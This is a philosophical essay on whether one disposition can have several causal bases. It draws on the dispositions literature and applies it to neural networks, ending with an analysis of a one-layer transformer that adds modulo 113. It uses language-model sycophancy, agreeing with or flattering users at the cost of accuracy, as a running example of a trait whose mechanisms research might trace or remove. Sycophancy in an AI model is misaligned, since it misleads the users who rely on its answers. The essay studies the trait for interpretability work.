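# Single and multiple causal bases for one disposition in a neural network

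## Dispositions, their causal bases and the weights of a network

A disposition is a property that an object has because of what it would do in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile, for example, because it would break if something struck it, and it is fragile even while untouched. People also have dispositions, such as cowardice and politeness, and trained neural networks seem to have them too. A language model, which is a network trained to continue text, can be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with its users or flatter them even when this makes its answers less accurate. Lasting behavioural dispositions of this sort are the model's traits.

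The causal basis of a disposition is whatever in the object is responsible for it. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argued in *Three Theses About Dispositions* (1982) that the same disposition may have different causal bases in different objects. A single neural network might also have several distinct mechanisms for one trait at the same time. It would then not be obvious what makes the trait one trait, and someone trying to get rid of it might remove one mechanism but leave another working.

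### A glass and its basis

*The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick 1999) describes how a blow breaks a fragile glass. The blow warps the glass, which strains its bonds. Some bonds give way, and their failure starts a chain reaction among the rest. The blow is the trigger, the circumstance in which the disposition shows itself, and the breaking is the manifestation, what the object does in that circumstance. The glass's type of bonding is the causal basis (or basis) of its fragility, meaning the property of the object that, given the trigger, produces the manifestation.

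Philosophers often call such a basis categorical, meaning that it is not defined by what it would do. Kistler, in *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties*, gives the example of being spherical, which depends on how far the points on a surface actually lie from its centre. Bonding is a less clear case, because saying that two atoms have a bond is arguably saying how they would behave if something pulled at them. McKitrick therefore allows a basis to be either categorical or dispositional.

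If the glass is packed in foam and struck, it does not break, though its bonding is unchanged. The foam is a mask, a circumstance that stops a basis from producing the manifestation without removing the basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) contrasts masks with devices that remove the disposition at the moment of the trigger. An electrical safety switch does this by cutting the current in a live wire as soon as an earthed conductor touches it. An object can also lack a disposition and yet behave as if it had it. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson imagined a cup of toughened glass that is not fragile but would break if knocked over, because a demon would shatter it with lightning.

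So behaviour is fallible evidence of a disposition in both directions. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen dispute the usual verdict on the parcel, holding that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Even on their view, the bonding is still there inside the foam, and that matters to someone tracing mechanisms.

### The three theses of 1982

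*Three Theses About Dispositions* states in its abstract that dispositions have a causal basis, are distinct from that basis, and are not causally active.

The argument for the first thesis starts from a deterministic world containing a fragile glass. If someone knocked the glass, it would break, and because the world is deterministic, some earlier condition would be causally sufficient for the breaking. The glass's contribution to that condition is the causal basis of its fragility. McKitrick finds two gaps in this argument. Determinism, in the sense that like conditions lead to like results, does not guarantee that every event has a cause. The argument also does not rule out that the glass's contribution is simply its fragility, with no further property underneath. Electric charge may be a bare disposition of this kind. The worry is slight for an artificial network, because its behaviour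 results from arithmetic that researchers can inspect number by number.

How many causal bases an object has for a disposition depends on what counts as a causal basis. Under the 1982 definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is the property or complex of properties that, together with the trigger, is "a causally operative sufficient condition" for the manifestation. So, given the laws of nature, anything that has the basis and is exposed to the trigger must show the manifestation. If a disposition manifests only with some probability, the basis must suffice for the relevant chance.

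Read literally, this definition is both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because the glass in the parcel has the bonding and receives the blow but does not break, so the definition has to presuppose ordinary background conditions. It is too lax because, if the bonding suffices, so does the bonding together with the colour of the glass. The word "operative" has to exclude the colour. The three authors suggest how in a passage quoted by Bucknell (2015) in *Dispositions*, where they refer to the "non-redundant parts" of such conditions. A whole basis is then a set of properties that suffices by itself, given the trigger and a normal background, and has no redundant parts. A partial basis is a part of such a set that suffices only together with the other parts.

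Other definitions of a causal basis are less strict. McKitrick counts any property of the object that is causally efficacious for the manifestation. Paterson, in *The Identity Theory*, requires only that a categorical property make a causal contribution, as certain polymer chains do when a stretched rubber band springs back. If a contribution is enough, almost anything complicated, above all a neural network, will have several bases for one disposition. The claim that a disposition has several bases is surprising only if each basis must be sufficient to produce the manifestation without the others.

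The best-known argument supports the second thesis, that a disposition is distinct from its basis. It relies on multiple realisation, the fact that one kind of disposition has different bases in different objects.

1. A pane of glass is fragile because of its molecular bonding, call it α. A shellac record is fragile because of its crystalline structure, β.
2. Suppose that a disposition is identical to its basis. Then fragility is identical to α, and fragility is also identical to β.
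3. If two things are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other. So α is identical to β.
4. But α and β are different properties.
5. So a disposition is not identical to its basis.

The argument is directed against David Armstrong's view that fragility is the microscopic property that causes the breaking. McKitrick points out that the argument assumes the identity must hold for all fragile objects if it holds for one. Without that assumption, it shows only that fragility differs from its basis in some cases. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson had a second argument, which applies even if fragility has only one actual basis, α. There could have been fragile things without α, so fragility and α are not identical in every possible world. If neither "fragility" nor "α" changes its reference from one possible world to another, the two are identical in every world or in none, so they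 are not identical in ours.

Stephen Mumford's reply distinguishes a property from its instances. Fragility in general is not identical to any one causal basis, but this pane's fragility is this pane's bonding, and that record's fragility is that record's crystalline structure. The two identities no longer share a term, so step 3 cannot combine them. Prior objected in a 1985 book that it is unclear how one instance could belong to two different properties. McKitrick's objection uses a 21-pound parcel on a scale that signals when a weight exceeds 20 pounds. If the parcel's weighing over 20 pounds is the same instance as its weighing 21, then so is its weighing less than 30. Its weighing less than 30 pounds would then have set off the signal, which is absurd. This counts against the view that instances are causes. I think most readers would grant that someone who only wants to block the transitivity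 argument can accept this result.

In 2005, Bradley Rives tried to apply the original argument to individual instances of properties. Suppose some of a vase's atoms are replaced with exactly similar ones. The vase survives, and it looks and behaves the same, so its fragility persists, but Rives claims that its earlier bonding is gone. One instance of fragility would then have had two bases in succession and could be identical to neither. Bucknell answers that a vase can survive losing some of its properties, so its survival does not show that this instance of fragility survived. Rives also individuates properties by the causal powers they confer. By that standard, if the vase behaves identically, the old and new bonding look like the same property. Both points seem sound, so Rives's argument does not appear to refute Mumford's reply.

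None of this affects the observation in step 1. Mumford accepts that different objects can be fragile for different reasons. Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023), in *Dispositions and Powers*, agree with the 1982 article and add that things other than opioids can also make us sleepy. They think this favours the view that a disposition is a second-order property, the property of having some basis or other that plays a given causal role.

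The third thesis, that dispositions are causally inert, follows from the other two if no event has two operative sufficient conditions, an assumption the authors acknowledge. If the basis already suffices for the breaking, "there is nothing left for any other properties of the object to do", and the disposition is one of those other properties. Jonathan Schaffer disputes this assumption with the example of a big round rock that hits a window. Each half would have been enough to break the pane, and both are operative. Kistler also rejects the conclusion, arguing that the dispositions of a whole object can be causally efficacious while remaining distinct from their microscopic bases.

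For networks, the assumption matters more than the thesis. If the assumption were right, two mechanisms that were each sufficient for the same flattering answer could never both operate on one occasion. Schaffer's rock example fits networks better, because they add up contributions from many components, and two contributions can both arrive when either alone would have been enough to produce the result.

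### Weights, activations and directions

A language model splits text into short pieces, represents each piece by a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by stored numbers, applies some further functions, and typically adds the result to its input. The network then assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The software picks one piece, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

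A network's weights are the numbers it stores. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes from the weights and a particular input. Software may keep some activations for the length of a conversation to avoid recomputing them, but each new input produces new ones. A product can remember its users between conversations without changing the weights, by storing text and feeding it back into the network.

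A sycophantic model is still sycophantic when nobody is using it. The trigger for its sycophancy might be a user who states a mistaken opinion and asks whether it is right, and the manifestation would be agreement. Without input the model has no activations, just as a glass on the shelf has no spreading cracks. The causal basis must already be present, so it must be the weights, with the software that runs them as part of the normal background. Activations correspond to the strain and cracks in a struck glass, the stages by which a basis brings about its manifestation.

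Prior, Pargetter and Jackson took their examples from cups and glasses, so treating weights as a causal basis is an inference from their definition. Kistler's example of *Aplysia*, a sea slug, makes that inference seem more plausible. The slug acquires a new disposition when it learns to respond to a new stimulus, and neuroscientists have traced the basis of such simple learning to changes in its nervous system. The definition's clause about probability is also useful here, because a model whose software picks words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, may agree with a given mistaken user seven times in ten. Its weights are then sufficient for that chance of agreement, but not for any particular answer.

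The whole set of weights underlies everything the model does, so naming it as the basis of one disposition would be correct but uninformative. Every part of a basis must contribute to the disposition, which is a reason to look for something smaller. A mechanism is a set of parts of the network, with their weights, that together carry out a computation leading to a behaviour. A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers identify as carrying out a given behaviour. It is a hypothesis about a mechanism, and it can include parts that do nothing or miss parts that matter.

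Much of the evidence about traits concerns directions in a network's activations. The activations at some place in the network form a list of *d* numbers, *h*, which is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which a feature or behaviour varies. If *v* is a vector of length one along that line, the dot product *h*·*v* measures how far the activations extend in that direction. Researchers might find that *h*·*v* is high just when a model is about to flatter someone.

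Such a finding is evidence of a causal basis, but it is not the basis itself. When the model is idle, *h* does not exist, so *h*·*v* has no value. The idle model still has weights that will write along *v* (produce activations with a component in that direction) when given a suitable input, and other weights that will read *v* (make later results depend on that component). Those weights are the candidates for the standing basis. Finding a single direction also does not show how many mechanisms there are, because separate groups of weights may write along it.

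Ablation means removing a component or direction to see what changes. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the part of the activations that lies along it, replacing the activation vector *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, where *v* is the unit vector in that direction. They can get the same effect by editing the weights so that no layer or earlier step can write along *v*, which shows how closely a direction is tied to the weights that produce it. If the flattery stops, the direction was needed, at least in that network and for those inputs, though it may have been only a partial basis. If the flattery continues, the direction may have played no role, or something else may have been able to produce the flattery without it.

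Steering strengthens or weakens a behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations *h*, giving *h* + *cv* for some chosen number *c*. If steering makes a model start to flatter, its weights turn *v* into flattery, but this does not show whether anything in the model would produce *v* in ordinary use. As with the demon's cup, an outside intervention can bring about the manifestation in an object that lacks the disposition.

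### Different models, later training and a single set of weights

Suppose two laboratories train two models separately and both turn out sycophantic. As with the panes and records in the 1982 argument, we can ask whether the same kind of mechanism is responsible in both cases. The answer depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Separately trained networks practically never have identical weights, so if the weights had to match, almost every shared trait would trivially be multiply realised. The interesting comparison is between computations: what information each mechanism takes in, what it does with that information, and what it passes on.

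A different question is what happens to the mechanism behind a trait when a model is trained further. This case is close to Rives's vase. If the model behaves as before although its weights have changed, the old mechanism may have survived or a new one may have replaced it. If the trait no longer appears in the model's behavior, training may have removed the mechanism, or left it intact and added something that counteracts it.

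Prior, Pargetter and Jackson described a physical counterpart, an object that has the bonding α together with an internal structure that swamps its effect, and judged that it is not fragile. McKitrick compares it to a glass with internal supports, which on her view is still fragile, with its fragility masked. Choi denies that anything inside an object can mask that object's own disposition, and several critics disagree with him. On either view, the old mechanism is still in the network's weights, and the behaviour may return if later training weakens whatever holds it back. An instruction at the start of a conversation to be blunt is an easier case, because it changes no weights. If it stops the flattery, it masks the disposition from outside, as foam does for a fragile glass.

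The remaining question is whether one set of weights can hold two or more bases for one trait at the same time, which is called plural realisation. McKitrick notes that nothing in the idea of a causal basis limits an object to one basis for each disposition. Evidence about the other two questions does not settle this one. A hundred models might be sycophantic through a hundred different mechanisms, with only one in each model. A model might also replace one mechanism with another during training and never have both at once. To show that two complete bases are present together, an experimenter has to show that each produces the manifestation in the same weights when the other is disabled.

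It is harder to count the causal bases of a disposition when it may have more than one trigger. A model may praise a user's bad poem through one mechanism and endorse the user's political opinions through another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses dispositions with several pairs of trigger and manifestation, and suggests that fragility may be one of them, since a fragile thing may break when twisted or shaken as well as when struck. Sycophancy could be a single disposition of this kind. The word could equally cover two dispositions, and their having different bases would then be no more puzzling than a glass's fragility and transparency having different bases. A clean test of whether one disposition has several bases would hold the trigger and the manifestation fixed and vary only the mechanism that connects them.

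## A vial with two poisons: two bases in one object

A vial of poison is a simple example of plural realisation. In *Dispositions and Token Identity*, Niall Paterson (2021) describes a vial that contains two deadly chemicals, DEATH1 and DEATH2. The trigger is that someone swallows the contents, and the manifestation is that the person dies. Either chemical alone would kill, so the vial seems to have one disposition, deadliness, with two causal bases at the same time.

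In ordinary multiple realisation, one bottle might be deadly because of DEATH1 and another because of DEATH2. We can construct cases like this one by putting both bases into one object. This works whenever the two bases can exist together, so the chemicals must not react with or neutralise each other.

### Cloth, lighters and half doses

J. L. Mackie gave another example in *Truth, Probability and Paradox* (1973). A piece of cloth can take water into its fibres and also hold water in the spaces between them. Mackie concluded that the cloth's absorbency has two separate bases: the molecular make-up of the fibres and the way they are spun and woven together.

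In his doctoral thesis, *Doxastic Dispositions*, Paterson (2018) was unsure about this example. Some philosophers hold that the basis of a disposition must be intrinsic to the object, and the spaces between the threads may not be. Packing the threads tightly enough to close the spaces would remove one of the cloth's ways of absorbing water, arguably without changing the cloth's intrinsic properties. But tight packing changes the arrangement of the threads, which Mackie named as the second basis. That arrangement is intrinsic to the cloth, though it may be extrinsic to each thread.

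A better reason for caution is that absorbency comes in degrees. A cloth that lost one of its two ways of holding water would still absorb some, but less than before. Each structure may be enough by itself if the manifestation is absorbing some water, but the cloth may need both if it is absorbing enough to dry a plate. Paterson's other everyday example, cigarette smoke, has the same problem, because many different chemicals in the smoke damage the lungs and that damage also comes in degrees. Death is all or nothing, so it is easier to say whether one chemical is enough to cause it.

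A lighter's disposition to ignite depends on its fuel, its flint and its sparker. None of these would produce a flame without the others, so each is a partial basis, and together they form one whole basis. Most machines have many partial bases for what they do. The vial is more unusual because it has two whole bases.

Suppose a different vial held half a lethal dose of each of the same two chemicals, and the two halves together were just enough to kill. Each chemical would then be only a partial basis, because neither would suffice alone. To distinguish this vial from Paterson's, one would have to know what each chemical would do on its own in the amount present, which a list of the ingredients would not show.

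Two whole bases can also have parts in common. A lighter with two flints, either of which could light the same fuel, would have two whole bases, each consisting of the fuel, the sparker and one of the flints. Something similar could happen in a neural network if two mechanisms started from different features of the input but passed their results to the same later layers.

### Jones and Smith

When an ordinary person drinks from the vial, both chemicals can act, so we can't tell from the death whether one would have been enough. Paterson therefore introduces Jones, who is perfectly resistant to DEATH1 but has no resistance to DEATH2, and Smith, who is perfectly resistant to DEATH2 but not to DEATH1. DEATH2 kills Jones, and DEATH1 kills Smith.

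Their resistances are masks. Jones's body stops DEATH1 from killing him, but it doesn't change the DEATH1 in the vial, which could still kill someone else. The foam around a fragile glass likewise left the glass fragile, but it prevented the breaking altogether, whereas Jones still dies. His resistance masks one basis of the vial's deadliness but not the deadliness itself.

It helps to add a fourth drinker, who is resistant to both chemicals:

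| Drinker | DEATH1 | DEATH2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | free to act | free to act | death |
| Jones | masked | free to act | death |
| Smith | free to act | masked | death |
| Person resistant to both | masked | masked | survival |

Paterson calls the vial's deadliness disjunctively realised. A disposition is disjunctively realised if it has two bases, C1 and C2, and its manifestation results from C1 and not C2 in some cases, and from C2 and not C1 in others. In any remaining cases, both bases contribute.

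Disjunctive realisation is possible because two bases of one disposition can have different masks. Disjunctive realisation is a stronger condition than having two whole bases. If everyone who resisted DEATH1 also resisted DEATH2, the vial would still contain two sufficient poisons, but there would be no one like Jones or Smith to show that both were sufficient.

### The argument against identity

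Mumford replied to the 1982 argument by claiming that each instance of a disposition is identical to an instance of its basis, and Paterson argues against this reply. David Armstrong had held a similar view of the mind. He held that each particular mental state is a physical state, but allowed that one type of mental state might correspond to an indefinite list of physical types.

A change of basis over time is not a serious problem for this view. Suppose that DEATH1 slowly decays into DEATH2, so that a vial is deadly throughout but for different reasons at noon and at midnight. An identity theorist can say that one instance of deadliness replaced another. Paterson makes this answer more plausible with the example of a poisoned pill. If someone removes DEATH1 from the pill, it stops being deadly. If someone then adds DEATH2, the pill becomes deadly again, and this seems to be a new instance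 of deadliness. It is hard to see why swapping the chemicals in one step should make a difference.

That answer is no help when both chemicals are present and nothing changes. To exploit this, Paterson needs a principle about when two instances of properties are really one. He takes the causal role of an instance to be the set of contributions it could make to what happens, in all the circumstances the object might be in. Identity theorists need a principle of this kind, since their usual reason for identifying a disposition with its basis is that the two have the same causal role. The argument then runs as follows:

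1. If two property instances belong to the same object at the same time and have the same causal role, they are one instance.
2. The vial's deadliness and its containing DEATH1 belong to the vial at the same time and have the same causal role. So the deadliness is identical to its containing DEATH1.
3. The same is true of the vial's deadliness and its containing DEATH2. So the deadliness is identical to its containing DEATH2.
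4. If two things are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other. So the vial's containing DEATH1 is identical to its containing DEATH2.
5. But these are different, because DEATH1 and DEATH2 are different chemicals.

The 1982 argument had the same form, but Mumford could answer it by pointing out that the pane's fragility and the record's fragility are different instances. Here there is only one vial, and both identities concern the same instance of deadliness.

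Steps 2 and 3 are open to an objection. Jones died because of the vial's deadliness, but DEATH1 contributed nothing to his death. The deadliness and DEATH1 therefore have different causal roles, so step 2 is false by the standard of step 1. The same objection applies to step 3 in the case of Smith's death. An identity theorist who raises this objection avoids the contradiction, but only by admitting that the deadliness is not identical to either chemical. The argument still limits the identity theorist's options, because accepting both identities leads to a contradiction, accepting just one would be arbitrary, and accepting neither requires finding some other basis.

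### Both chemicals together

Perhaps the vial's disposition has just one basis, which is that the vial contains both DEATH1 and DEATH2. This seems right for the ordinary drinker, in whom both chemicals act.

Paterson answers that if a combination of two properties contributes to an effect, each property must contribute to it. Suppose a door opens only for things that are both round and red. When a red ball opens it, the ball's shape and colour both contribute. If the door instead opens for red things of any shape, the ball's roundness contributes nothing, so the door opens because the ball is red, not because it is both red and round. Likewise, if the vial's deadliness were the property of containing both chemicals, DEATH1 would have contributed to Jones's death. But Jones is resistant to DEATH1, so it did not contribute.

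Someone could reject this principle about combinations. People say that a team won a match even if one player never touched the ball. McKitrick also finds it counter-intuitive that when one property is efficacious, every property that entails it must be inert, and containing both chemicals entails containing DEATH2. But if a combination can be efficacious despite having an idle part, there is no obvious reason to limit it to the two poisons. The vial's deadliness could equally be its containing DEATH1, DEATH2 and a drop of food colouring. The 1982 requirement that a basis have no redundant parts excludes the colouring, but it also excludes the combination of the two poisons, since the vial would still be deadly if either one were removed.

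The deaths of Jones and Smith are better evidence than pouring the DEATH2 away and observing that what remains is still deadly. If we poured it away, an identity theorist could say, as with the pill, that one instance of deadliness has replaced another. In their case, nobody alters the vial, and the same mixture kills one of them through DEATH2 and the other through DEATH1.

An identity theorist might instead identify the disposition with the disjunctive property of containing DEATH1 or DEATH2. Paterson objects that such properties have no effects of their own, because one chemical or the other produces the whole effect. In his thesis, he adds that if disjunctions could be causes, there would be far too many causes. For example, DEATH1-or-water would count as a cause whenever DEATH1 killed someone.

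McKitrick is less dismissive of disjunctive properties. Opiates, in her example, have different constituents and structures, but they seem to form a natural class because they all relieve pain by binding to the same receptors in the brain. She contrasts them with the properties that might provoke an animal to attack, such as being red, oscillating or smelling of blood. If DEATH1 and DEATH2 both kill by blocking the same receptor, they are more like the opiates, and it is less clear that their disjunction has no causal role.

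Paterson's second objection does not depend on whether disjunctions can be causes. Anyone who accepts a disjunctive basis for this vial could have accepted one for fragility in general, such as having molecular bonding α or crystalline structure β, and would then have had no need to retreat from kinds to instances. An identity theorist might answer that the list of bases for one vial is short and complete, while the list for all fragile things may go on indefinitely. That could be a reason for treating them differently, but the identity theorist would have to defend it.

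### Two instances of deadliness

A second reply is that the vial has two instances of deadliness, one identical to its DEATH1 and the other to its DEATH2. Armstrong calls it "piling" when one object has the same property twice at the same time, and philosophers usually regard piling as a serious drawback. Paterson thinks that this reply fails even if we accept piling. If the two instances of deadliness are of the same type, and each is identical to an instance of a chemical, the two chemical instances must also be of the same type. But DEATH1 and DEATH2 are different types of chemical.

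This argument seems too quick, because Mumford held that one instance can belong to two types. A pane's fragility, for example, is an instance both of fragility and of a certain kind of bonding. On that view, the DEATH1 and the DEATH2 in the vial can without contradiction share one type, deadliness, and differ in another.

Prior doubted that one instance could belong to two properties. Schneider, writing about mental and physical properties, argues that identifying their instances is incoherent if properties are universals, meaning things that many objects can literally share. These objections are serious, but the vial doesn't strengthen them, because they apply to any identity between instances of different properties, even in an object with just one basis.

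Paterson's thesis has a plainer objection, that people do not talk this way. We would say that the vial is poisonous for more than one reason. We would not say that a glass has two fragilities, or that someone whose belief has two bases is in two states of believing the same thing. This objection has some weight, but ordinary speakers rarely need to count instances of properties, so their habits may not settle the question.

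A related suggestion is that the chemicals are deadly but the mixture is not. Paterson concedes that this might work for the vial, but he doubts that it works for beliefs, which belong to a whole person rather than to parts of one. Traits seem like beliefs in this respect. If a language model is sycophantic, the whole model agrees with its users, whatever mechanisms are responsible.

### Two different dispositions

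The third reply is that the vial has two dispositions of different kinds, both called "deadliness". John Heil, who thinks that a word like "fragile" covers a range of similar properties, would probably say this. This reply is the hardest to answer because it challenges the assumption that there is a single disposition.

Paterson's answer relies on the premise that dispositions are distinguished only by their manifestations. Flammability differs from elasticity, for example, because flammable things burn and elastic things deform and recover their shape. He adds that two bases can have different masks but exactly the same manifestation.

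His example is a vial of several *E. coli* strains that all produce Shiga toxin. Some bacteria resist antibiotics by pumping the drug out or neutralising it, others by changing the site where it would bind. A drug might therefore disable one strain and leave another unharmed, even though both kill in the same way. If only manifestations matter, the vial has one deadly disposition with several bases.

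The premise has some independent support. Barbara Vetter proposes that a thing is fragile if it could break easily, and her account does not mention a trigger. But many descriptions of dispositions do name one, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the disposition to cause death in response to being ingested. A liquid that kills anyone who swallows it and a gas that kills anyone who inhales it have the same manifestation, so on Paterson's premise they have the same disposition. Yet the triggers seem to matter, especially to someone deciding what precautions to take.

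Paterson may not need such a strong premise. DEATH1 and DEATH2 have the same trigger as well as the same manifestation, since each kills when someone swallows it. The vial would therefore have one deadly disposition even if triggers also counted in telling dispositions apart. Paterson concedes that including triggers would split the disposition, even in the bacterial case, but this seems unnecessary. To get two dispositions, an opponent would have to build the absence of particular masks into the triggers. One trigger would be ingestion by someone not resistant to DEATH1, and the other ingestion by someone not resistant to DEATH2.

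Anyone who did this consistently would also have to divide fragility into breaking when struck without foam, breaking when struck without internal supports, and so on for every possible mask. Someone who accepts Choi and Gundersen's verdict on the packed glass might accept some of these divisions. For most purposes, though, dividing dispositions this finely would make them too numerous to be useful.

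An opponent could also argue that there are two manifestations. Suppose DEATH1 stops the heart and DEATH2 stops the lungs. A doctor might call these two different manifestations, and then Paterson's own premise would imply two dispositions. In his thesis, Paterson responds that the two chemicals might kill in exactly the same way, perhaps by blocking the same kind of receptor, and differ only in properties that affect how something could mask them. For example, Jones's liver might break down DEATH1 before it reached the receptor but do nothing to DEATH2.

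This is a possible case with one manifestation and two bases, but that depends on how we describe the manifestation. If it is simply death, almost any two poisons in a vial would be bases of one disposition, while hardly any two would be if it includes every detail of how the person died. I see nothing in the vial that makes one of these descriptions the correct one, so we have to choose between them on other grounds, such as what we want to predict or prevent.

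Finally, Paterson answers that an identity theorist who divides dispositions this finely should also do so across objects. If one vial has two dispositions because it can cause death in two different ways, then the pane and the record have two different dispositions because they break in different ways. The 1982 argument would then fail because they would not share a disposition, and the identity theorist could have kept identifying kinds with kinds.

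### Whom the argument affects

The argument threatens people who respond to multiple realisation by identifying instances of dispositions with instances of their bases. Paterson objects that moving to instances gains them nothing, since multiple realisation occurs there too. They may still be able to reply that the vial has two instances of deadliness, if one instance can belong to two types, but they would have to accept an odd way of counting.

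Others identify instances for different reasons. Some, for example, think that only instances exist and that a type of property is just a class of instances that resemble one another. Paterson says he does not object to them. He also exempts from his criticism Sydney Shoemaker's view that a disposition is identical only to a part of its basis.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson can also accommodate the vial, because *Three theses about dispositions* denies that a disposition is identical to its basis. Suppose deadliness is the second-order property of having some property or other that kills when someone swallows the object. DEATH1 and DEATH2 are each enough to give the vial this property. Their claim that dispositions are inert is harder to defend in the case of the ordinary drinker, because it assumes that no event has two operative sufficient conditions, and the drinker's death may well have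 two.

We can look for two bases without settling any of these disputes, because everyone involved agrees that the vial contains two chemicals and that either one alone would kill an ordinary drinker.

### Masking one basis and sparing the other

Jones and Smith give a test for any system that may have two bases for one disposition. A researcher keeps the object, the trigger and the manifestation the same, then finds one circumstance that masks only the first candidate basis and another that masks only the second. If the manifestation occurs in both circumstances, each candidate can produce it without the other.

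Both halves of the test are necessary. Jones's death shows that DEATH2 is enough to kill, but if he were the only drinker, DEATH1 could be harmless. Masking both candidates together, as in the last row of the table, is also useful. If the manifestation still occurs, either there is a third basis or the masks are not working. If masking either candidate by itself prevents the manifestation, they are probably partial bases. A lighter, for instance, may fail because its flint is wet or because its fuel is too cold to vaporise.

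The test also avoids counting one basis twice. McKitrick points out that if a cape's being red belongs to a set of properties sufficient to provoke a bull, another sufficient set includes its being crimson instead. But it is hard to imagine a circumstance that would stop the cape's crimson from provoking the bull while leaving its redness able to do so. A circumstance can block one of DEATH1 and DEATH2 without blocking the other, which is a good reason to count them as two.

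Failing to find such a circumstance is weaker evidence, because two poisons might happen to share all their antidotes, or nobody may have met someone like Jones yet.

It is also important to mask a basis instead of removing it, where possible. Taking DEATH1 out of the vial might cause some harmless ingredient to turn into DEATH2. The vial would still be deadly, even though it never had more than one whole basis at a time. Something comparable could happen when researchers alter a neural network. Subtracting a direction from the activations during a single run is fairly close to masking, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Permanently editing the weights is closer to removal. Even the subtraction may change how the rest of the network behaves on that run, so it is not a perfect mask.

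The hardest part is knowing what a mask has stopped. In principle, someone could establish that Jones resists only DEATH1 by testing him with tiny amounts of each poison from separate bottles. The mechanisms in a network are not already separated in this way, and the same weights may take part in several of them. Researchers therefore need other evidence that an intervention has disabled one mechanism and spared the other. This evidence is easiest to get when the network is small enough for them to work out what each part computes.

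## A small network that adds on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that only does addition modulo 113. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, adds them, and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the network outputs 13. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of 113.

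This ability is a convenient disposition for counting causal bases. The trigger is a pair of numbers and the manifestation is their correct sum, so it is clear whether the manifestation has occurred. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but with only one layer. Its first weights turn each input number into a list of 128 numbers. An attention step combines the lists for the two inputs, and 512 units called neurons process the result, each giving zero unless its input is positive. The last weights score each of the 113 possible answers, and the network outputs the highest-scoring one.

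### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers 0 to 112 around several circles. Each circle has a frequency *k*, and each number is *k*/113 of a full turn past the one before it. On the circle with frequency 14, for example, 55 is 92/113 of the way round and 71 is 90/113 of the way round. Adding these gives one full turn plus 69/113, which is the position of 13.

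The network carries out these rotations with standard trigonometric identities. Write *w* for 2π*k*/113.

1. The first weights supply cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) for the inputs *a* and *b*.
2. The attention step and the neurons multiply these to get cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and they get sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) in a similar way.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the last weights turn these two results into cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
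4. The last weights also add up the waves from the different frequencies.

The score for *c* is therefore approximately

S(*c*) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where αₖ is the strength of frequency *k*. In the network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely, the sum runs over the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. This formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the scores.

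Each frequency mostly has its own neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in the neuron's activation, and each frequency's neurons contributed only waves of that frequency to the scores. So it is reasonable to ask whether each frequency is a basis of the ability to add.

Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network significantly worse, while deleting everything else slightly improved it. Four more networks, which differed from the first only in their random starting weights, each used a different set of three or four frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31. This is ordinary multiple realisation if different frequencies count as different bases.

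### How much one frequency can do

In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough. The wave cos(2π*k*(*a*+*b*−*c*)/113) equals 1 only if *k*(*a*+*b*−*c*) is a multiple of 113. Because 113 is prime and *k* is smaller than 113, this happens only if *a*+*b*−*c* is a multiple of 113, so *c* is the right answer. One frequency would not always be enough on a 12-hour clock, where frequency 2 would put 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock in the same place.

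But the margin is tiny. The next highest value of the wave is cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so the right answer wins by only about 0.0015 on a scale from −1 to 1. Every frequency has this same margin, but the closest wrong answers differ. For 55 + 71, the closest rivals to 13 are 5 and 21 at frequency 14, and 55 and 84 at frequency 35. Adding the waves together therefore helps, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another:

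| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 0.279 |
| 29 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 0.518 |

If the five frequencies have equal strength, the highest-scoring wrong answers to this sum are 29 and 110, which each average 0.518. The margin is then about 0.48, roughly 300 times the margin for a single frequency.

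A real network needs a margin because its scores are not exact. The 5 percent of variation that the formula leaves unexplained gives a rough idea of the errors. If all five waves had height 1, it would correspond to a typical error of about 0.36 in a candidate's total score. That is far larger than a margin of 0.0015 but much smaller than the margin of about 2.4 that the five waves have together. The comparison is crude because the real strengths are unequal and some of the unexplained variation may be regular rather than random.

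A network could enlarge a small margin by enlarging its weights. The scores determine probabilities, and to make the right answer 100 times as probable as the next most probable answer, the network would have to multiply a single wave by about 3,000, but the average of the five waves by only 10. Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so would have discouraged multiplying a single wave by 3,000. Multiplying by that much would also have enlarged any errors from earlier in the calculation.

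Whether frequency 14 is a whole or a partial basis therefore depends on how much noise the network must tolerate. Each of the five frequencies is a whole basis when there is no noise, but only a partial one under realistic noise, when it takes several together to make a whole basis. The definition of a causal basis presupposes a normal background, which includes the level of noise. Similarly, half the dose of poison that would kill one drinker might be enough to kill a much smaller one.

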